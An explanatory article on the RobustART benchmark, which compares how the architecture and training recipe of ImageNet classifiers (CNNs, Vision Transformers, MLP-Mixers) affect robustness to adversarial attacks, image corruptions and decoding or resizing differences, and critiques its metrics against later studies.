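# RobustART: a benchmark of how architecture and training affect the robustness of image classifiers

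## What RobustART set out to test and how it measured robustness

*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that measures how the robustness of image classifiers depends on the design of the network and the way its developers train it. An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. The list has 1,000 labels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. Researchers usually measure clean accuracy, the share of undisturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robustness is a separate property, defined as how well the classifier keeps its correct answers when its input images change in ways that shouldn't matter.

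The best-known kind of disturbance is the adversarial example. Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. An attacker looks for an altered image $x_{adv}$ such that

$$f(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - x_{adv}\| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The inequality on the left means that the classifier gets the altered image wrong. The one on the right limits the size of the alteration. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the difference between the two images, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest difference the attacker may make. If the budget is small enough, a person sees no difference. The attacker computes the alteration for one particular network, usually from the network's gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel to increase the network's error.

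A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies small learned filters across the whole image, so its early layers pick up local patterns such as edges and its later layers combine them. ResNet is the standard example, and its 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is the usual reference point. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and relates them by self-attention, which updates each patch with a weighted mix of all the others and computes the weights from the patches' content. DeiT and Swin are ViT variants. An MLP-Mixer also works on patches but mixes information between them with plain fully connected layers, whose weights are the same for every image after training. In 2021, Transformers and MLP-Mixers were new to image classification, and most of what researchers knew about robustness came from studying CNNs.

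### What earlier benchmarks left out

Most robustness benchmarks of the time ranked defenses, which are methods designed to make a network resist attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021), the most prominent, collected published defenses and ran the same strong set of attacks on each, because many defenses had turned out much weaker than their inventors reported. This is a good way to find out which defenses work, but it makes the contribution of a network's architecture hard to isolate, because the leaderboard entries also differ in training method and sometimes use extra data. Croce and colleagues warned readers to take such differences into account.

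The entries also covered a narrow range. By the paper's count, 96 of the 127 leaderboard entries used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, 18 used the related CIFAR-100, and the other 13 used ImageNet. Every model that RobustBench offered for download was a variation on ResNet or on WideResNet, a ResNet with broader layers, so a reader in 2021 could not have used RobustBench to compare a Transformer with a CNN. The leaderboards have since widened. In a May 2026 copy of the project page, Croce and colleagues list a Swin Transformer first in the ImageNet table for attacks.

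Earlier work had compared architectures under other disturbances. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested a series of CNNs on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs. They found that performance on these images improved steadily from AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to ResNet-50, and concluded that most of the gain came from better accuracy on clean images. Their study predates Vision Transformers and does not cover attacks.

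Tang and colleagues set out to fill the gap on ImageNet with a single benchmark covering both attacks and other disturbances. The twelve authors came mainly from Xianglong Liu's group at Beihang University in Beijing and from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. Others worked at the University of California, Berkeley, Johns Hopkins University, the University of Oxford and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the retailer JD.com. The first version of the paper, dated September 11, 2021, covered 44 architectures and more than 80 trained models. The fourth, dated January 14, 2022, covered 49 architectures and more than 100 models. These counts refer to architectures designed by human engineers. The project's README also mentions over 1,200 networks from neural architecture search, in which a program generates and tests candidate designs.

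### One recipe for many networks

The study has two parts. In the first, Tang and colleagues trained different architectures under nearly the same settings and compared their robustness. In the second, they held the architecture fixed and trained it with and without a given technique, such as a form of data augmentation or adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated as the model learns). If two ResNet-50s differ only in whether their training included a technique, then the technique explains the difference in their scores, apart from the randomness of training.

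RobustART's comparison of architectures relies on training every network with the same settings. Each network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 512 images. Training used basic augmentation, which makes simple random changes to the images, such as cropping. It also used label smoothing of 0.1, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct label and spreads it over the labels, so that the network isn't pushed towards complete certainty.

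The settings differed slightly between models. CNNs were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's weights a little after each batch, while Transformers and MLP-Mixers were trained with AdamW, which also adapts the size of the adjustment for each weight. Transformers tend to train badly with plain SGD, so there was a practical reason for the split, but a gap between CNNs and Transformers under this recipe could be due partly to either the optimizer or the kind of network. Comparisons within one family, such as between a small and a large ResNet, don't have this problem. Some members of the EfficientNet family, a group of CNNs, also received larger input images than the rest.

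A shared recipe also can't be neutral, because one hundred epochs with light augmentation may be close to ideal for one architecture and well short of it for another. The experiment shows how architectures compare under this recipe, not how they compare when each gets the training that suits it best.

### Adversarial noise: attacks, budgets and scores

Tang and colleagues sorted disturbances into adversarial, natural and system noise. They used nine attacks to produce adversarial noise. The README for *RobustART* shows the toolkit's main methods. The simplest, FGSM, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction. PGD takes many small steps and, whenever the altered image exceeds the budget, replaces it with the nearest permitted image. MIM adds momentum, so each step partly continues the direction of the previous ones. AutoAttack, the standard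 on RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the previous ones failed. Three use gradients, and the last, Square Attack, works by trial and error from the network's outputs alone.

Each attack needs a norm and a budget. RobustART uses three budgets per norm, each a quarter of the next larger one. The values here follow the appendix because the main text labels the ℓ2 values as ℓ1.

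| Norm | What it adds up | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | the absolute changes of all pixel values | 1600 | 400 | 100 |
| ℓ2 | the squared changes, followed by a square root | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | nothing: it takes the largest single change | 8/255 | 2/255 | 0.5/255 |

The ℓ∞ row is the easiest to picture because an ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight levels, and 0.5/255 by up to half a level, which is less than the file format can record. A study of undefended networks needs a budget this small because differences between them can show only if the attack leaves some correct answers. On the RobustBench page, Croce and colleagues list a normally trained ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Other ordinary architectures would probably also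 score at or near zero at that budget.

The score for a single attack at a single budget goes by the abbreviation AR. It is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under the attack:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\text{images correct both before and after the attack}}{\text{images correct before the attack}}.$$

Worst-case attack robustness (WCAR) has the same denominator, but its numerator counts only the images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack in a set.

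Suppose a classifier labels 8 of 10 images correctly. Attack A breaks 3 of the 8, and attack B breaks 4, including 2 that A also breaks. AR is 5/8 for attack A and 4/8 for attack B. Together the attacks break 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 different images, so 3 survive both and WCAR is 3/8. WCAR cannot exceed the lowest AR in the set, and it falls well below that when different attacks succeed on different images. WCAR is the better measure of security because a real attacker may try several methods and needs only one to work.

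RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, instead measures robust accuracy as a share of all images, including those the classifier got wrong before any attack, which gives 3/10 in the example. The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. A weaker classifier might label only 4 of the 10 images correctly and still get 2 of them right under both attacks. Its WCAR would be 2/4, or 50%, against 37.5% for the better classifier, but its robust accuracy would be 2/10 against 3/10.

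AR and WCAR are useful for measuring how fragile a network's correct answers are, since images it already got wrong have no bearing on that. But the denominators of two networks contain different images. A less accurate network will mostly get the easy images right, and these are plausibly harder to attack successfully, which would raise its score. Multiplying clean accuracy by WCAR gives the worst-case accuracy over all images (here 8/10 × 3/8 = 3/10). Anyone who uses these scores to compare networks of unequal accuracy should do that multiplication first.

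### Natural noise: corrupted, difficult and unfamiliar images

No attacker is involved in natural noise. Tang and colleagues took four existing datasets for it, two of them from Hendrycks and Dietterich. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, among them motion blur, fog, snow and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The scoring method that Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. For each corruption $c$ they add up the classifier's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

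$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. RobustART's tables give 1 − mCE instead, so higher is better.

The published numbers don't fit that label, at least not with AlexNet as the baseline. Tang and colleagues report 41.4 for a ResNet-50 with 76.3% clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7% for a ResNet-50 with almost the same clean accuracy (76.1%), which would make 1 − mCE equal to 23.3%. A score of 41.4 would require an mCE of 58.6%, better than the 62.2% for the far larger ResNeXt-101 in the same 2019 study. It is much more likely that 41.4 is plain average accuracy on the corrupted images. Croce and colleagues report an average accuracy of 39.48% on those images for a standard ResNet-50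 and 21.12% for AlexNet. Dividing the two error rates, 60.52 by 78.88, gives 76.7%, which matches the mCE that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured.

The benchmark's ImageNet-C column is best read as average accuracy on corrupted images. The label is technically defensible because Hendrycks and Dietterich allow any baseline in the denominator of mCE, and if the baseline is a network that is always wrong, 1 − mCE equals average accuracy. This barely affects comparisons within RobustART, but its figures are not comparable with mCE values from other papers. In such a comparison, a ResNet-50 would appear to have improved by 18 points. The ImageNet-C score also depends directly on a network's clean accuracy, because it counts every image, while AR and WCAR divide clean accuracy out. A network can therefore rank differently on attacks and corruptions partly because the scores are calculated differently.

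The 2019 results show how much this matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich computed both mCE and a relative version, which first subtracts each network's clean error so that it measures only the decline under corruption. Lower is better on both. ResNet-50 scores much better than AlexNet on mCE (76.7 versus 100) but worse on the relative version (105 versus 100).

ImageNet-P, their other dataset, tests stability. It consists of short sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes very slightly from one frame to the next, for instance by sliding one pixel to the side. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes:

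$$\text{FP} = \frac{\text{number of label changes}}{m \times (n-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of sequences and $n$ the number of frames in each, so that the denominator counts every step from one frame to the next. (In sequences of random pixel noise, where the frames have no natural order, each frame is compared with the clean original.) Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps when the photograph was merely growing or shrinking. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout is perfectly stable by this measure. Tang and colleagues used the mean over the kinds of perturbation.

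ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O contain unaltered photographs. ImageNet-A holds difficult pictures of familiar objects, and the score is accuracy. Its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which puts ResNet-50, and probably its close relatives, at a disadvantage in comparisons of architectures. ImageNet-O holds pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes. No label is correct for these, so the test is whether the network's confidence is low enough to distinguish them from ordinary images. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). To compute it, one flags every image whose confidence falls below a threshold as unfamiliar. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar images that are flagged. Varying the threshold traces the curve, and the area under it is 1 if every unfamiliar image gets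 lower confidence than every ordinary one.

### System noise: the software between the file and the network

System noise is the least familiar of the three types. Before a network receives an image, software decodes the file into pixel values and resizes the picture to the dimensions the network expects. System noise comes from slight differences in how programs do this. Developers often train with one library and deploy with another, for example because a phone or camera doesn't support the first. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset ImageNet-S to measure the effect. Yan Wang, Ruihao Gong and Fengwei Yu worked on both that paper and RobustART.

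The differences come from ordinary steps in decoding and resizing images. A JPEG file stores an image as the strengths of wave-like patterns, which the decoder turns back into pixels using a calculation called the inverse discrete cosine transform. Some libraries use a faster, less exact version of this calculation. When resizing an image, the software must estimate pixel values at positions where the original has none. Nearest-neighbor interpolation copies the closest pixel, bilinear interpolation averages the four around the point, and bicubic interpolation fits a smooth surface to sixteen. Even the same method can give different results in different libraries because of rounding. When Wang and colleagues shrank an artificial 6-by-6 test pattern with nearest-neighbor interpolation, the Pillow library returned an all-black image and OpenCV returned an all-white one.

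ImageNet-S covers three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and six resizing variants (the three interpolation methods in both Pillow and OpenCV). It varies one stage at a time and keeps the other at its default. On real photographs, changing the decoder hardly affected a ResNet-50, which scored between 77.38% and 77.41% with all three. The same network scored between 76.7% and 78.0% across the resizing variants. Another undefended network in Wang and colleagues' tests fell from 75.6% to 70.6% when nearest-neighbor interpolation replaced the bilinear default.

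RobustART's score for system noise, NSD, is based on the standard deviation of a network's accuracy across these variants, and a smaller deviation counts as greater robustness. For the ResNet-50 just mentioned, the standard deviation is about 0.55 percentage points across the resizing variants and 0.014 across the decoders. The score doesn't depend on how high the accuracy is, so a network with 40% accuracy under every decoder and resizing method would be rated more robust than this ResNet-50.

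## How architecture affected robustness

Tang and colleagues trained 49 architectures with nearly the same settings, and no kind of network was the most robust to every disturbance. CNNs led on natural and system noise, while Transformers and MLP-Mixers led on adversarial noise. These were the top five networks on each test:

| Rank | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack (ℓ∞) | All attacks (WCAR) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-S |
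|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | ResNeXt-101 | ViTAE-S | ViT-B/32 | ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-101 | Swin-B | ResNeXt-101 | EfficientNet-B4 |
| 2nd | WideResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViTAE-S | WideResNet-101 | WideResNet-101 | ResNeXt-101 | Swin-B | DenseNet-201 |
| 3rd | RegNetX-6400M | DeiT-B | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | Swin-S | Swin-T | ResNeXt-50 |
| 4th | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101 | RepVGG-B3 | RegNetX-6400M | ViTAE-S | ResNeXt-101 |
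| 5th | Swin-B | ViTAE-T | Mixer-L/16 | RepVGG-B3 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Swin-S | ResNet-152 |

The letters B, L, S and T stand for base, large, small and tiny models, and the number after a slash is the width of a patch in pixels. ResNeXt is a ResNet whose layers work in parallel groups. RegNetX, RepVGG and DenseNet are other CNNs. ViTAE is a Transformer with some convolutions.

The claim about natural noise fits ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, where CNNs take all of the top five places. It fits less well on ImageNet-A, where the Transformer Swin-B ranks first, and on ImageNet-O, where four of the top five are Transformers. The ImageNet-C ranking also resembles the ranking by clean accuracy, with the same two networks on top, which is expected because the ImageNet-C score counts every image. EfficientNet-B4 ranks first on system noise, but it received larger input images than most of the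 other networks, so the comparison isn't like for like.

Swin scored more like a CNN than like the other Transformers, doing comparatively well on natural noise and badly under adversarial attack. It computes attention within small windows instead of across the whole image, and it merges patches into coarser ones from stage to stage, much as a CNN does. Tang and colleagues suspect that these features explain its scores. But ViTAE also uses features of CNNs, and it came first under AutoAttack, so their explanation is incomplete or wrong.

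Robustness could also differ widely within a family. WRN-101-2 (the WideResNet-101 in the table) and RepVGG-B3 are both CNNs with almost the same number of parameters and clean accuracy. At the small budget, WRN-101-2 had a WCAR of 9.6 and RepVGG-B3 had 4.1. Under PGD alone, with ε = 0.5/255, they scored 36.6 and 23.7, respectively.

### Size, depth and input resolution

Within most families, larger networks did better on clean images and on all three types of noise. But larger versions of MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, which are CNNs for phones and other weak hardware, were not reliably more robust.

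From B0 to B4, larger EfficientNets were more robust to PGD when the attack used an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, but less robust when it used an ℓ∞ budget. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the larger networks take larger input images (224 pixels a side for B0, 240 for B1 and 260 for B2). The definitions of the norms support this. An ℓ∞ budget applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can make the full change to 35% more pixels in B2's images than in B0's. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets cap the total change regardless of image size.

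To study such features one at a time, Tang and colleagues used supernets, which are large networks that contain many smaller ones. Leaving out some layers or channels, or using only the middle of each filter, gives a subnetwork that works without separate training. They used a method called BigNAS to train three supernets, one based on MobileNetV3 and two on ResNets with different building blocks. At each training step, they drew four subnetworks and used their errors to update the shared weights.

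They then drew 200 random subnetworks from each supernet, 600 in total, to study size. They used the other 600 to study four features separately: input size, kernel size (the width of the convolution filters), depth, and expand ratio (how much a block widens its data internally). For each feature, they drew 50 subnetworks per supernet and held the other features fixed.

Larger subnetworks were more robust to attacks and natural noise, except that size didn't help the MobileNetV3 subnetworks against attacks. Size had no apparent effect on robustness to system noise. In all three supernets, robustness to attacks rose with the number of layers in the last stage (the group of layers nearest the output) and with the sum of the kernel sizes. It fell as the input images got larger. The depth of the other stages and the kernel size in any single stage had no clear relationship with robustness to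 attacks.

The result on input size supports the explanation for EfficientNets, but the evidence is weaker than 1,200 subnetworks would suggest. They all take their weights from three training runs, so a peculiarity of one run could appear in hundreds of them.

### Attacks across families

An attacker who can't see inside a network can compute an adversarial image on a substitute and try it on the target. Tang and colleagues tested this between their architectures with FGSM. Attacks usually succeeded more often within a group (ordinary CNNs, lightweight CNNs, or ViTs, DeiTs and MLP-Mixers) than between groups. Swin and ViTAE fell in between. They resisted attacks from other families better than the other Transformers did, and attacks computed on them transferred better to every other family. The results were almost the same at all three perturbation budgets.

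The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also reports that attacks transfer poorly between CNNs and ViTs. An ensemble of the two is harder for an outside attacker to fool because a single perturbation is unlikely to work on both.

### How much depends on the attack and its budget

The ranking of architectures varied with the strength and type of attack. With PGD at ε = 0.5/255, DeiTs were more robust than ResNeXts, but at 2/255 the order reversed. ViT did better than ResNet under AutoAttack but worse under FGSM. AutoAttack is the more reliable test here because FGSM takes only one step, and a network that resists a one-step attack can still be easy to fool with several steps.

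The Transformers' advantage is mostly against extremely small changes, and the rankings have little practical meaning above the smallest budget. ViT-B/16 had a WCAR of 22.3 at the small budget, 0.06 at the medium one and zero at the large one. It classified 33,331 of the 50,000 test images correctly, but only about 21 of those were still classified correctly under every attack at the medium budget. Mixer-B/16 had similar scores of 19.9, 0.10 and zero.

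### Did the shared recipe favor CNNs?

The comparison between families has a weakness, because Tang and colleagues trained CNNs with a different optimizer from the other networks. In their own tests, the choice of optimizer affected the robustness of CNNs. They also set weight decay, which pulls the weights gently towards zero, to 0.0001 for CNNs and 0.05 for Transformers and MLP-Mixers. The learning rate was much smaller for Transformers and MLP-Mixers than for CNNs.

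The bigger problem is that the shared recipe suited Transformers badly. Tang and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 with its usual recipe, which adds stronger data augmentation such as Mixup (blending pairs of training images and their labels) and AutoAugment (automatically chosen combinations of image changes). The scores were quite different:

| ViT-B/16 | Shared recipe | Usual ViT recipe |
|---|---|---|
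| Clean accuracy (%) | 66.7 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-O, AUPR (%) | 18.5 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet-P, flip probability (%) | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-S, standard deviation (points) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| WCAR, small budget (%) | 22.3 | 18.7 |

Every score for natural and system noise improved. On ImageNet-C, the Transformer ViT-B/16 matched ResNet-50's score of 41.4, so most of the original gap between the two networks came from the training recipe. This doesn't show that Transformers are more robust than CNNs, because ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, and the larger CNNs at the top of the ImageNet-C ranking scored higher than both.

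The claim about adversarial noise is better supported. At the small budget, ViT-B/16's worst-case accuracy over all test images was 14.8% with the shared recipe and 14.0% with the usual one. WRN-101-2 had a WCAR of 9.6, so its worst-case accuracy could not have exceeded 9.6% even with perfect clean accuracy.

Tang and colleagues defend the shared recipe by pointing to the contradictory conclusions of earlier studies, most of which trained ViTs with heavy augmentation and CNNs without it. In RobustART's tests, augmentation usually improved robustness to natural noise and reduced robustness to attacks, so in an unequal comparison, an effect of training can look like an effect of architecture. Their criticism is fair, but removing augmentation for every model puts Transformers at a disadvantage if they depend on it more than CNNs do. A fuller test would also train CNNs with the Transformers'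 recipe.

### Giving CNNs the Transformers' recipe

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*. Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins University was an author of both studies. The researchers compared ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) with DeiT-S (22 million) and trained both for 100 epochs. When each network was trained with its own recipe, clean accuracy was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S, so clean accuracy could not explain differences in robustness.

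DeiT-S did much better than ResNet-50 on natural noise, scoring 12.2% against 3.2% on ImageNet-A, with an error of 48.0 against 57.9 on ImageNet-C. Training ResNet-50 with the full DeiT recipe barely helped, giving 4.5% and 55.6. Bai and colleagues then searched for the best combination of optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation for ResNet-50, and reached 6.3% and 52.3, still well short of DeiT-S. Training ResNet-50 to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S didn't close the gap either. Bai and colleagues concluded that the Transformer's self-attention-like architecture was responsible for the difference.

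This is the reverse of RobustART's result. On ImageNet-C, the two studies seem to disagree about the Transformer but not the CNN. Bai and colleagues label their scores mCE, which is normally scaled by AlexNet's errors, but 57.9 is far too low for a standard ResNet-50 on that scale, so these too are almost certainly plain average error rates. If so, their ResNet-50 classified 42.1% of corrupted images correctly, close to the 41.4% in RobustART. Their DeiT-S classified 52.0% correctly, compared with 41.5% for RobustART's larger ViT-B/16 trained with its usual recipe. Training details may explain the difference, since DeiT-S and ViT-B/16 share a basic design, but neither group tested this.

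Switching ResNet-50 to the Transformers' recipe lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, while training ViT-B/16 with RobustART's light augmentation lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points. A shared recipe close to standard CNN training therefore hurts Transformers much more than a Transformer recipe hurts CNNs, and RobustART's ranking on natural noise applies mainly to training with light augmentation.

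Bai and colleagues found that the Transformer DeiT-S was modestly more robust than ResNet-50 to very small adversarial changes. Under AutoAttack, with each pixel changed by at most 0.001 (about a quarter of a brightness level), DeiT-S classified 22.1% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 17.8%. When the limit was raised to 4/255, the accuracy of both models fell to zero.

DeiT-S's advantage over ResNet-50 disappeared once both networks had adversarial training and the same activation function, the simple formula a network applies to each value between layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S uses a smooth function called GELU. Switching the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from ReLU to GELU raised its AutoAttack score at 4/255 from 26.4% to 35.5%, the same as DeiT-S, so the activation function accounted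 for the gap.

Data augmentation also explained the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under attacks that paste textured patches onto an image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 52.4% after training with RandAugment, which applies random image changes, and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another.

### Individual design choices

Later studies weakened the case that self-attention itself protects against natural noise. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that CNNs with a few redesigned elements can outperform Transformers on unfamiliar kinds of images. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested ConvNeXt, a CNN that adopts many design choices from Transformers but not self-attention. It was as robust as the best Transformers, and sometimes more robust,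 but neither family was better overall. RobustART (2021) included no CNN of this generation.

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) studied architecture at a finer scale in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. They tested all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201. Each network in this collection repeats a small cell, and the cells differ only in the operations on their six connections. Each network had its own training run on each dataset, so the results don't have the shared-weights problem of RobustART's supernets. The setup is less realistic, however, because the images are tiny and the collection contains no Transformers.

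Jung and colleagues found that average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 21% to 40% among 408 networks with the same number of parameters. The most robust cells tended to place convolutions one after another. Selecting for clean accuracy was a poor way to find robust networks. The search method that did best on clean accuracy found networks that scored 94.65% on clean images but only 18.7% under a strong version of PGD at 1/255. Another network in the collection scored 54.0% under the same attack. Network rankings on different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, which supports RobustART's advice to test against many kinds of noise.

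These experiments used ordinary training. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, asked which design choices help CNNs that undergo adversarial training on ImageNet. One concerns the shape of the network. For a network with $n$ stages, where stage $i$ has $D_i$ blocks and its filters produce $W_i$ channels, they defined the width–depth ratio as

$$\text{WD} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

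The most robust networks had width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, making them deeper and narrower than ResNet-50, which has a ratio of 32. Smooth activation functions also helped, as did a convolutional stem, in which the first layers apply overlapping filters instead of cutting the image into separate patches. Together, these changes raised the AutoAttack accuracy of an adversarially trained WRN-101-2 from 42.0% to 48.9% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adversarial training matters far more than architecture, since networks trained without it score at or near zero at that budget.

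The sum in the formula excludes the last stage because, according to Peng and colleagues, reducing that stage's capacity improves robustness. In RobustART's supernets, however, subnetworks with deeper last stages were more robust. Both findings may be right, because Tang and colleagues tested normally trained subnetworks, while Peng and colleagues worked with adversarially trained networks and larger budgets. But it would be unwise to assume that a deeper last stage generally improves robustness.

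Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, also found that convolutional stems made both ViTs and ConvNeXts markedly more robust. The improvement was even larger against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

Current leaderboards don't settle whether CNNs or Transformers are more robust. A Swin Transformer led RobustBench's ImageNet table in May 2026, although Swin did comparatively badly under attack in RobustART. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench ranks a CNN first, a WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy, and no Transformer ranks above 43rd in a 2025 copy of that table by Croce and colleagues. The leading CNN was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, so its rank doesn't reflect architecture alone. The differences between the families also remain unexplained. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision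 Transformers* (2026), existing comparisons mostly measure performance and don't analyze what attention does during adversarial training.

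## How training techniques affected robustness

Tang and colleagues switched 11 training techniques on or off, one at a time. Covering all 49 architectures would have taken too much computing time (the first version of the benchmark had already used about 20 GPU-years), so they chose between one and six networks for each technique:

| Technique | Networks |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mixup, AugMix, weight averaging, label smoothing | ResNet-50, RegNetX-3200M, ShuffleNetV2, MobileNetV3, ViT-B/16, Mixer-B/16 |
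| AdamW instead of SGD | ResNet-50, RegNetX-3200M, ShuffleNetV2, MobileNetV3 |
| Dropout | EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3, ViT-B/16, Mixer-B/16 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 |
| Weight re-parameterization | RepVGG-A0, RepVGG-B3 |
| Self-supervised training (MoCo v2) | ResNet-50 |
| Knowledge distillation | ResNet-18 |

ViT-B/16 was the only Transformer in these tests and Mixer-B/16 the only MLP-Mixer, so any result for "Transformers" comes from a single network. The first version also has no error bars for repeated training runs, so small effects are hard to trust.

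For some techniques, the networks being compared differ in more than the technique. One example is pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,841 classes, eleven times as many images as the standard ImageNet training set. The pre-trained networks trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet-21K and then for 30 on the standard set, so they also had far more training than the networks that were not pre-trained.

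### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training looks for network weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|\leq\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}, y; w) \right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of the network's error. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted alteration that causes the greatest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images, averaged over the training set.

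Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Tang and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each image, they took 20 steps of size 0.002 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, keeping the total change to each pixel within 8/255, or about 0.031. They then updated the network's weights once using the altered images. Since every step needs its own gradient calculation, each update requires roughly 21 gradient calculations instead of one.

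Standard adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% and ViT-B/16's from 66.7% to 60.1%. The CNNs became more robust to attacks but less robust to natural and system noise.

Tang and colleagues also tried a half-and-half scheme, which trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. The results for ViT-B/16 depended heavily on the rest of the recipe:

| ViT-B/16 | Shared recipe | Shared recipe, half-and-half | Usual ViT recipe | Usual ViT recipe, half-and-half |
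|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget (ε) | none | 16/255 | none | 0.5/255 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 66.7 | 70.0 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| WCAR, small budget (%) | 22.3 | 51.7 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| Worst-case accuracy over all images (%) | 14.8 | 36.2 | 14.0 | 56.6 |

The bottom row shows clean accuracy multiplied by WCAR. By this measure, the scheme made ViT-B/16 about two and a half times as robust under the shared recipe and four times as robust under the usual one.

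The gain in clean accuracy under the shared recipe is surprising, since adversarial training normally lowers it. But the shared recipe had left ViT-B/16 poorly trained, and its 70.0% accuracy with adversarial training is still well below the 75.1% that the usual recipe achieved without it. The adversarial images may have supplied some of the data augmentation that the shared recipe lacked. Under the usual recipe, which already has plenty of augmentation, adversarial training slightly reduced clean accuracy and also lowered the score on ImageNet-O, the test with unfamiliar objects.

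The WCAR of 75.8 also needs a caveat because the network was trained with a budget of 0.5/255, the same as the small budget for ℓ∞ attacks in the test. At the large budget, its WCAR was 0.002, effectively zero. Standard PGD training didn't converge under the usual recipe.

Mixing in adversarial images made ViT-B/16 much more robust to small attacks under both recipes, but the other benefits depended on the recipe, and standard PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points. RobustART called adversarial training "universally effective" for Transformers and MLP-Mixers, but these results support a narrower claim.

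In the first version, Tang and colleagues wrote that adversarial training largely improved both clean accuracy and robustness to all three types of noise for Transformers and MLP-Mixers. The fourth version limits the claim to robustness, probably because the method changed. In the first version, they trained on a mix of adversarial and clean images with a budget of 16/255, which matches the later half-and-half scheme under the shared recipe. The fourth version separately reports standard PGD training at 8/255, which lowered ViT-B/16's clean accuracy.

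### Does adversarial training help other Transformers?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested more Transformers in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models, including normally trained, pre-trained and adversarially trained versions of several networks. For adversarial training, they used a budget of 4/255 and, to save time, only three PGD steps.

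They measured accuracy on ten test sets. Three contain ordinary ImageNet photographs or close equivalents, and seven contain corrupted, stylized or otherwise unusual images. These are the averages over all ten:

| Network | Normal training | Adversarial training | Pre-training on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.1 | 30.2 | not tested |
| ConvNeXt-L | 51.0 | 44.4 | 57.4 |
| ViT-S | 34.0 | 35.2 | 44.6 |
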